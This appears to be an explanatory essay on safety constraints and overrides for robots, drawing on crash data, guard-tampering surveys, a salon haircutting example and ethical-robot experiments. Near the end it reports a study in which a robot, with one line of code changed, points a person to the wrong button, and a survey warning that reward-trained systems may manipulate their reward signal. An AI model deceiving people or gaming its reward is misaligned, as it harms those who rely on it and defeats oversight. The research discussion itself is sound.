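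*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is a study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator. It combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states, yielding a dataset of 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

Nobody knows exactly how far each of these cars travelled, so the researchers used crashes that the brakes should not affect as a substitute. Let r be the number of crashes in which a car hit the vehicle in front, and c the number of these control crashes. In its simplest form, the estimated reduction is

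E = 1 − (r₁/c₁)/(r₀/c₀),

where 1 marks cars with the system and 0 marks cars without it. If cars without it had 1,000 rear-end crashes for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it had 509, E would be 49.1%. That is the reduction PARTS found, after adjusting for differences in drivers, vehicles and road conditions. For crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3%.

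The records show whether a car was built with the system, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so the estimate includes drivers who had switched it off. If they made up 10% of the total, the reduction among everyone else would be about 55%. The lower figure is more useful for judging a default that people can override, because it measures the protection's effect in practice.

The same cars protected people outside them much less. Pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in motor vehicles by 8.5%. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few of these crashes for the result to be statistically significant.

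An earlier study by IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, found a larger effect. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. According to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, there was also no difference at speeds of 50 miles an hour or more. When the motoring organisation AAA tested recent systems after dark, they missed an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time. High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely, as Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports.

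A car in front is much easier to detect than a pedestrian in dark clothes because it is large, made of metal and usually moving in the same direction. A gloved hand under a ham is more like the pedestrian. The braking results therefore support default constraints strongly where sensors detect the hazard reliably, but only weakly where they don't, even though the stopping mechanism is much the same in both cases.

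Weight matters too. In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), each 1,000-pound decrease in vehicle weight was associated with about 4% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with automatic braking. A robot arm also takes longer to stop with a heavy load, so its base layer has to account for the weight of whatever is in the gripper.

The braking systems have improved as manufacturers gained experience. PARTS found that they prevented 46% of rear-end crashes for vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. A manufacturer that supplies the same protection to a whole fleet can learn from patterns in crashes that a single driver would see too rarely to recognise.

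### Factory robots and defeated guards

Industrial robots usually work in separately assessed cells, so their accidents show where that approach is weak. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were maintaining the robot.

The number of deaths is small, but without knowing how many hours people spent near robots, we can't tell from it whether separate assessment works better than built-in limits. The maintenance deaths are more informative. A fence protects only people who stay outside it, and technicians have to go inside. A speed limit in the controller could still protect them there if it remained active while they worked.

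Workers also bypass protective devices on purpose. In 2006 the HVBG, then the umbrella organisation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey on tampering with machine guards. It estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time, and linked tampering to about a quarter of accidents at those machines. Tampering let workers work faster, see the workpiece better and avoid interruptions, particularly when setting up a machine or looking for a fault.

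People give much the same reasons for removing the guard from a table saw, although most of them work at home rather than in supervised factories. An assessment that assumes the guard will stay on is therefore unreliable in either place. But moving the protection into software will not solve the problem if the software gets in the way as much as the guard did. A technician has less reason to disable a default limit that lets her see the blade turn slowly than one that keeps the motor off.

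### What is known about humanoid and home robots

Most public information about injuries from general-purpose robots comes from isolated incidents and allegations. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. If his account is accurate, the door incident was a near miss. Figure called his claims false and said it had fired him for poor performance.

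Simpler home robots have hurt people in ways their makers may not have expected. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and she had to call emergency services to get free. The vacuum was weak and slow, so a limit on speed or force would have made little difference. It needed a limit on what could enter the brush, or a way to detect hair.

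Counts of such incidents will be misleading if they come only from manufacturers. The Power Tool Institute says its members, who make more than half of the small table saws on the market, received reports of 25 blade injuries from those saws in six years. The Commission used hospital data to estimate almost 30,000 for all small saws in a single year. Most people with a badly cut finger evidently go to a doctor and never contact the company that made the saw. A robot maker could also receive few reports of the injuries its robots cause, unless the robots record every collision themselves.

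Small fleets are another obstacle. If 1,000 humanoids worked for a year without injuring anyone, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 injuries per 1,000 robots a year. Large stationary table saws cause 3.06 medically treated injuries per 1,000 saws a year, so a year without an injury would show little more than that the humanoids were no more dangerous than these saws.

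### One flaw in every robot

Building protection into a common base layer also means that a mistake there can affect every robot that uses it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible default after most collisions. Because the whole fleet ran the same software, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct it.

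Suppose 1,000 shops each have a robot arm, and each shop's developer has a 5% chance of making a particular dangerous mistake. On average, 50 arms will be dangerous. If the shops share one base layer whose makers have the same 5% chance, the average is still 50, but either none of the arms will be dangerous or all 1,000 will. The shared layer is safer on average only if its makers take more care than the separate developers would. They can spend more on testing because the expense is spread over 1,000 arms, but a mistake they miss would still make every arm dangerous.

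A shared flaw is also easier to find. If a flaw causes one injury per 10,000 days of work, a shop with one arm would run it for 27 years, on average, before the first injury. Among 1,000 arms with the same flaw, the first injury would happen after about ten days. If the maker then took a month to send out a correction, about three more people would be hurt. This advantage depends on people reporting the first injury to someone who can connect it to the other arms.

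Robot software is much easier to correct than saws are. The Power Tool Institute says that owners cannot add SawStop's brake to an existing saw, and the Commission expects a cabinet saw to last 24 years on average, so a rule for new saws would take decades to reach every workshop. A robot maker can correct a speed limit overnight, but the update could introduce a new mistake, so it would be wise to try each one on a few robots first. Such a trial can catch frequent errors but is likely to miss rare ones. If a maker tested an update on 20 of its 1,000 robots for a month, a flaw that injures someone once in 10,000 robot-days would have only about a 6% chance of causing an injury during the test.

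## Can a robot with default constraints still handle hard cases?

A default constraint can have no mistakes in it and still not suit a particular job. For example, a robot that always keeps moving blades at least 10 cm from people can't cut anyone's hair. The software maxim that hard things should be possible means developers must be able to program a robot for such a job without removing the protection for other people in the room.

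### Legitimate exceptions

A customer who wants a haircut is asking for a blade to work a few millimetres from her scalp. A robot that assists in surgery may have to injure a patient to help her, by holding a scalpel against skin or pulling a wound open. Surgery requires relaxing the limits on both distance and force, but only inside the area the surgeon has marked.

A rescue may require a robot to exceed only its force limit. Suppose a warehouse worker weighing 70 kg stands in the path of a forklift truck, and a humanoid has one second to pull him a metre to the side. Accelerating him takes about 140 newtons, and if his feet drag, friction may add another 270. A robot with a force limit of 100 newtons could not move him that far in time.

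The salon customer can agree to the exception while in the chair, and the patient can agree before the anaesthetic. The worker has no time to agree, so the robot's maker and the warehouse owner have to decide in advance whether the robot may grab people, and on what evidence.

### Who may change a limit

The maker first has to decide which constraints anyone can change. It might let a salon reduce the distance between clippers and a scalp but let nobody switch off the emergency stop. Within that range, people should be able to waive only their own protection, apart from special cases such as a parent agreeing for a child. But anyone in the room should be able to make the robot more cautious, for example by stopping the arm. Even a passer-by who has misunderstood what it is doing should be able to stop it, because a needless stop usually does very little harm.

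An override can be too hard to obtain as well as too easy. Factory workers bypass safety guards that get in their way, and a hairdresser who needed ten minutes of paperwork for each customer would soon look for a way around the whole base layer. Someone should therefore prepare and test each override in advance, including its task, its time limit and the constraints that stay fixed, so that granting it takes a few seconds.

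### An override for one haircut

Laboratories have built robots for parts of this job. *Design and Evaluation of a Hair Combing System* (2021) describes a general-purpose arm that combs the hair of people with limited mobility, along a path that starts where the user chooses. *TeleHairing* (Huang, Vilkki and colleagues, 2026) presents remote control by a person as a baseline for robotic haircutting.

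Suppose a salon wants a robot arm to trim hair with electric clippers, without remote control. A comb guard, a row of plastic teeth, holds the blade 6 mm from the skin. The table gives illustrative limits for one haircut.

| Limit | Default | During the haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Clippers to the customer's scalp | 10 cm | Contact allowed with the comb guard on |
| Clippers to the customer's eyes | 10 cm | 4 cm |
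| Clippers to anyone's hands | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Clippers to other people | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Force of the clippers on the head | No contact | 10 newtons |

The 4 cm limit comes from how quickly the customer can move. If she turns her head at 0.3 m/s and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to start retreating at the same speed, the gap closes by 3 cm. Another centimetre allows for errors in the camera's measurements. With this limit the robot can't trim eyebrows, so the hairdresser has to do them.

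If the clippers are already touching her head when she turns, she pushes them back by the same 3 cm before the arm responds. A flexible mounting with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre would then press on her with 9 newtons. A rigid arm can't give way by 3 cm, so the force would rise far above the limit before the software could react. The override should therefore work only with a flexible mounting. *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care* (2025) reports that a soft robot hand was safer than rigid ones in close contact with a head, and that its bending helped to show how hard it was pressing.

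Two people should have to approve the override. The hairdresser confirms that the comb guard is on, since the customer may not know how to check, but only the customer can agree to let the clippers touch her head. The customer could also hold a switch that cancels the override when she lets go. The European Union requires a similar control for running a machine with its guard off. But some people with limited mobility, who might benefit most from such a robot, can't grip a switch, so the salon would need an alternative such as a spoken command or a helper.

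The customer also needs to know what she is agreeing to at each moment. *CoRI* (2025), a paper on how robots can communicate their intentions, includes a task in which a robot trims the hair on a person's forearm. The reference description of the robot's approach to the arm tells the person to relax and keep the arm steady, and that the clippers are not touching them yet.

The override ends when the haircut is finished, after 20 minutes, or as soon as the camera loses track of the customer's head. The clippers may be touching her at that moment, which the default forbids. In the barrier filter described earlier, h = d − 0.1, so at contact h is −0.1. With α = 2, the condition ḣ ≥ −αh requires the arm to back away at 0.2 m/s or more. The required speed falls as the arm retreats, so if it moves at exactly that speed, the clippers are about 8.6 cm from her head after one second. They should keep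 running until they are clear of her hair, because a stopped blade can grip the hair and pull it.

The robot should record who granted the override, which limits changed, when it began and ended, and the largest force on the customer's head. If someone gets hurt, investigators can then tell whether the limits were wrong or the arm exceeded them. Forces and times are enough for this, so the salon doesn't have to keep video of its customers.

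Single measurements can miss harm that builds up. Thirty gentle passes over the same patch of skin may leave it raw, even if each one stays within the force limit. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes keeping a running total of a machine's deviations from acceptable behaviour, on the grounds that earlier ethical governors evaluate only single actions or short plans.

### Ranking rules and weighing harms

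Nobody can prepare an override for an unforeseen situation. Suppose the customer faints halfway through the haircut and slides towards the floor. To catch her, the robot has to press on her ribs with far more than 10 newtons. A safety filter's constraints can rule out every command, but this robot's constraints still permit it to let her fall.

Strict ranking settles such conflicts with fixed priorities. Weld and Etzioni's planner, for example, put some constraints above the user's order and others below it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rank harm to humans above harm to the robot. Each predicted outcome has a harm score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. The program keeps only the actions with the lowest total score for humans. If several remain, it keeps those with the lowest score for the robot.

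Weighing adds the harm scores together instead. Suppose one action scores 1 for the customer and 10 for the robot, because it wrecks the arm to spare her a slight bruise. Another scores 2 for her and 0 for the robot. Strict ranking picks the first. If the program multiplies the human's score by a weight w, the totals are w + 10 and 2w, so it picks the first only if w is greater than 10. With one person, one robot and whole-number scores no higher than 10, any weight above 10 gives the same result as strict ranking. Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can reproduce a veto.

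If a self-driving car ranked avoiding any risk to a person above avoiding any material cost, it would never set off, because every journey carries some risk. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* raises the question of how a car should trade a small probability of injury against the near-certainty of a large material cost. A strict ranking can settle this only if someone chooses a probability of injury below which the risk is ignored.

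Adding up harm works only if the scores are right. If a collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, three collisions add up to 12, so a robot that minimised the total would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. Strict ranking doesn't prevent this if, as in Dennis and colleagues' version, all humans share one rank and the program adds up their scores. Explicit rules can prevent some of these trade-offs. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines such rules with a continuous risk estimate.

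### Simulating each possible action

Ranking and weighing both require knowledge of what each action would lead to. Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England once wrote that robots could not be ethical. He had changed his mind by the time of Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), because he thought a robot could predict the consequences of its actions by simulating them. He argues on Robohub that a program can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue.

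Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, start with a robot and a human both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates four actions and scores each outcome for harm.

| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the human reaches the hole |
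| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |

If every action left the human equally safe, the robot would choose one that was safe for itself. Here the actions differ, so it chooses the one least harmful to the human, which is to collide with her. A fixed rule against touching people would forbid the only action that keeps her out of the hole.

The choice depends on how certain the prediction is. If the human falls with probability p when the robot stands still, the expected harm is 10p. A collision has a harm of 4, so colliding is worthwhile only if p is above 0.4. The human may have already seen the hole and be about to step around it, in which case the robot would knock into her without preventing a fall.

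Winfield and his colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, took the place of the human. The first robot's laptop ran simulations about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement every half second. Each simulation looked ten seconds ahead, so the robot could compare about 30 actions in that time.

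Thirty actions may be enough for a robot that only chooses where to roll. An arm with seven joints, each able to turn either way or stay still, would have 2,187 combinations for a single movement, and checking them all would take about 36 seconds at the same rate. Faster computers help, but the salon robot would also need to simulate how a fainting person falls, which is much harder than predicting a robot that rolls in a straight line.

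### Two people in danger

With one endangered robot, the rescuer succeeded in every run. It drove towards the other robot, whose own collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole. The researchers next sent two robots towards the hole at once, starting at equal distances from it. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper:

| Robots saved | Runs | Share of runs |
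|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| Exactly one | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The rescuer therefore saved at least one robot in about 58% of runs. Winfield writes that it clearly had time to save one in the other runs, but that it "sometimes dithers". It set off towards one robot, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time.

This happened because the program made a new choice every half second, with no memory of the last one. When both robots were in similar danger, a small change in their positions could reverse the decision, and the program did not favor a rescue already under way. The rescues that did occur depended a lot on chance, because slight differences in when and where the robots started made one of them appear to be in danger first.

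A programmer could easily prevent the dithering by making the robot choose at random and stick to its choice. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had given his fictional robots a similar random element. Winfield and his colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. That is a good reason not to decide whom the robot should save, but the robot could commit to either rescue without that decision.

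These trials also show that a perfect record on an easy case can reveal little about a hard one. The robot had the same program and faced the same hole in both cases, but adding a second endangered robot reduced its success rate from 100% to 58%. Similarly, if a salon robot gives 10,000 ordinary haircuts without cutting a customer, we know that its limits suit ordinary haircuts, but not what it would do if someone fainted.

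### The Ethical Layer

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) turns this approach into a separate Ethical Layer that developers can add to an existing controller. One module generates possible actions, a second predicts their outcomes, a third evaluates those outcomes, and a fourth, which the researchers did not build for their tests, explains the choice to people. Ethical settings could differ between applications or users, so the layer is a possible place for overrides.

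They tried the layer on a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall, with another as the human. The arena had two tables, and the researchers could designate either as dangerous. For each possible action, the layer calculated where both robots would end up and gave each one a safety value

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is its final distance in metres from the dangerous table. The value is about 0.08 at the table and 0.92 half a metre away. The layer considered the human to be in danger if her value was 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 cm.

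If nobody had given an order and the human was safe, the layer added the two values together. Otherwise it counted only the human's. This reproduces Asimov's ranking, in which protecting people comes before obeying them, and obeying them comes before the robot's own survival. In four experiments, the robot behaved as follows:

- With no order and no human in danger, it turned away from the dangerous table.
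- When the human ordered it to go there, it went.
- When the human walked towards the dangerous table, it blocked her path.
- When she had also ordered it to go to the other table, it stopped her first and then carried out the order.

Blocking a person from approaching a running slicer is right if she has not noticed the danger. But a technician looking for a fault may understand the danger, and this safety layer would block him too. It therefore needs overrides as much as a fixed distance rule does.

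Vanderelst and Winfield then sent two humans towards two dangerous places at different speeds. The sensible choice is to stop the faster one, who has less time left, and then try to reach the other. The robot saved the slower one instead, because it chose the single action with the highest total value, and stopping someone early would leave them further from danger than stopping them at the last moment. A program that planned two rescues in a row would probably have begun with the faster human. The researchers had not foreseen this behaviour, and proposed using formal verification to find such problems.

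Dennis and colleagues had already tried verification on a simplified version of the wheeled robots' task, using a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that whenever the robot believed a human was in danger and had a clear path to them, that human did not fall. This held for both humans, which they would not normally expect, since the robot might have to choose between them. It held because of where the robot's first move happened to take it, and a different rule for choosing that move would have changed the result.

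### Turning the same software to harm

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can also use that prediction to hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) illustrates this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. In the experiment, a human had to choose one of two buttons on the floor, and only the robot had the correct answer. The robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one. It calculated a value q_h, which was high if the human ended up away from the wrong button, and a value q_e, which was high if the robot did.

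With the robot set to maximise q_h, it let the human continue if she was heading for the correct button and pointed to the other one if she was not. The researchers then changed one line of code:

| Value the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|
| q_h | Helped the human find the correct button |
| q_e | Went to the correct button itself and ignored her |
| −q_h | Pointed her to the wrong button when she was heading for the right one |

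The third version gained nothing by misleading her. It relied on a model of her behaviour in which she would follow its advice.

A limit on distance or force would not have prevented this, since pointing hurts nobody physically. The same trick can also work on default constraints. If software measures the distance from a blade to a hand to keep them apart, someone could alter it to bring them together. The altered software could make the arm cut people, but nobody could use it to deceive them, because it contains no model of a person's goals or trust.

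Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs governance backed by legislation, because people must be responsible for what robots do. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because it shows how little a programmer has to change, but the researchers had full access to the code. Engineering can still make it harder for others to get that access, and the records an override produces would help authorities enforce such laws.

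### What people will accept

A robot may also need exceptions to rules about honesty. Chen, Surendran and colleagues asked people when deception was acceptable in two situations (*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, 2022). In one, an older adult was learning to sort pills and might give up in frustration. In the other, a child was losing at Connect Four, a board game, and the adult or robot playing against the child could lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

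In early 2020, 100 lay people gave their own opinions, and 22 ethics experts applied formal theories to the same situations. The researchers tested whether answers about the pills differed from answers about the game. A p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for judging a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

| Basis of the answers | p-value, one mistake each | p-value, serious difficulty |
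|---|---|---|
| Lay people's own opinions | 0.055 | Below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism (overall welfare) | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics (universal duties) | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory (fairness) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care (needs and relationships) | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics (good character) | 0.125 | 0.008 |

Difficulty counted as serious when the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly or the child had lost five games in a row. In these cases, deception was significantly less acceptable with the pills than in the game on every basis except social justice theory. Most people would expect this, because a mistake with pills can kill someone.

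The results after a single mistake are much weaker. The test counts only people whose answers differed between the two situations. It gives a p-value of 0.031 when six experts' answers differ, all in the same direction, and 0.063 when five do. So the apparent contrast between the ethics of care and Kantian ethics could depend on one expert. The researchers also left out "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' responses about the pills and 38% of those about the game.

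Chen and colleagues want to build a robot that can switch between ethical frameworks. Their results suggest a simpler arrangement for a base layer, in which the robot is honest by default and exceptions can be made for games but not for medical tasks. But people may expect different behaviour from a robot than from a person. Scheutz and Malle describe how to investigate this by asking people to judge a robot and a human in the same life-and-death dilemma.

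### Fast rules and slower reflection

Benjamin Kuipers, the computer scientist who wrote the e-HAIL article, doesn't think any simple fixed set of rules is enough for people or robots. He would correct a robot's quick rules later through feedback and reflection, a process he compares to how children learn to behave.

In the salon, a fast rule might make the arm lift the clippers away and stay still whenever the customer moves suddenly. If she faints and hits her head, a slower process could later compare what happened with the alternatives and conclude that the arm should have moved the clippers clear and then supported her. A new rule based on that conclusion would help only customers who faint later, which is a serious weakness when mistakes cause permanent injuries.

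If each robot rewrote its own limits after a bad experience, an arm that had once caught a falling customer might start grabbing people who were only bending down to pick up a bag. It would be safer for the robot to suggest changes and for people to test and approve them before they enter the base layer.

Kuipers also argues that people should be cautious about how much power they give a machine until it has handled a wide enough range of situations well. Trust takes a long time to build, and one bad decision can destroy it. He suggests that if robots are exact copies, trust that one earns or loses could extend to all the others. That is reasonable for a job they all do in the same way, but a long record of safe haircuts is little reason to trust the same model with surgery.

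### Constraint, subgoal or main goal

The Future of Life Institute's *Survey of research questions* asks whether ethics should be a constraint on a machine's actions, one of its subgoals, or its main goal. A constraint is like a minimum distance from a blade, while a subgoal is like a penalty for coming close to it. If ethics is the main goal, a haircutting robot tries to do what is best for the people around it, and cuts hair because that is helpful.

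According to the survey, constraints are appropriate for near-term machines such as self-driving cars but unlikely to be robust enough for much more powerful systems. They could fail, for example, because such a system can consider so many plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 satisfies the wording of every constraint but still causes serious harm. A robot that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of having such a plan among them. A system that compares 100,000 would have about ten, and would choose one if it achieved the goal better than all the harmless plans. Constraints therefore need to have fewer gaps as systems get better at finding unusual solutions.

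The survey also argues for making ethics the main goal because people would then be more likely to discover and correct mistakes in the machine's ethics. Ordinary use shows people little about a constraint that rarely applies, whereas a main goal affects every decision. But so does a mistake in that goal, as the example of the robot with the minus sign showed. The survey also warns that very capable systems trained by reward may try to manipulate the reward signal instead of doing what people intended.

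Tests on weaker machines can't settle the question, because a much more powerful system would have actions and plans available that those machines lacked. The survey suggests building simulated worlds as ethically complex as the real one, but acknowledges that values such as courage and love are hard to reproduce there. A salon arm, by contrast, has few tools and movements, so its makers can test most of what it can do.
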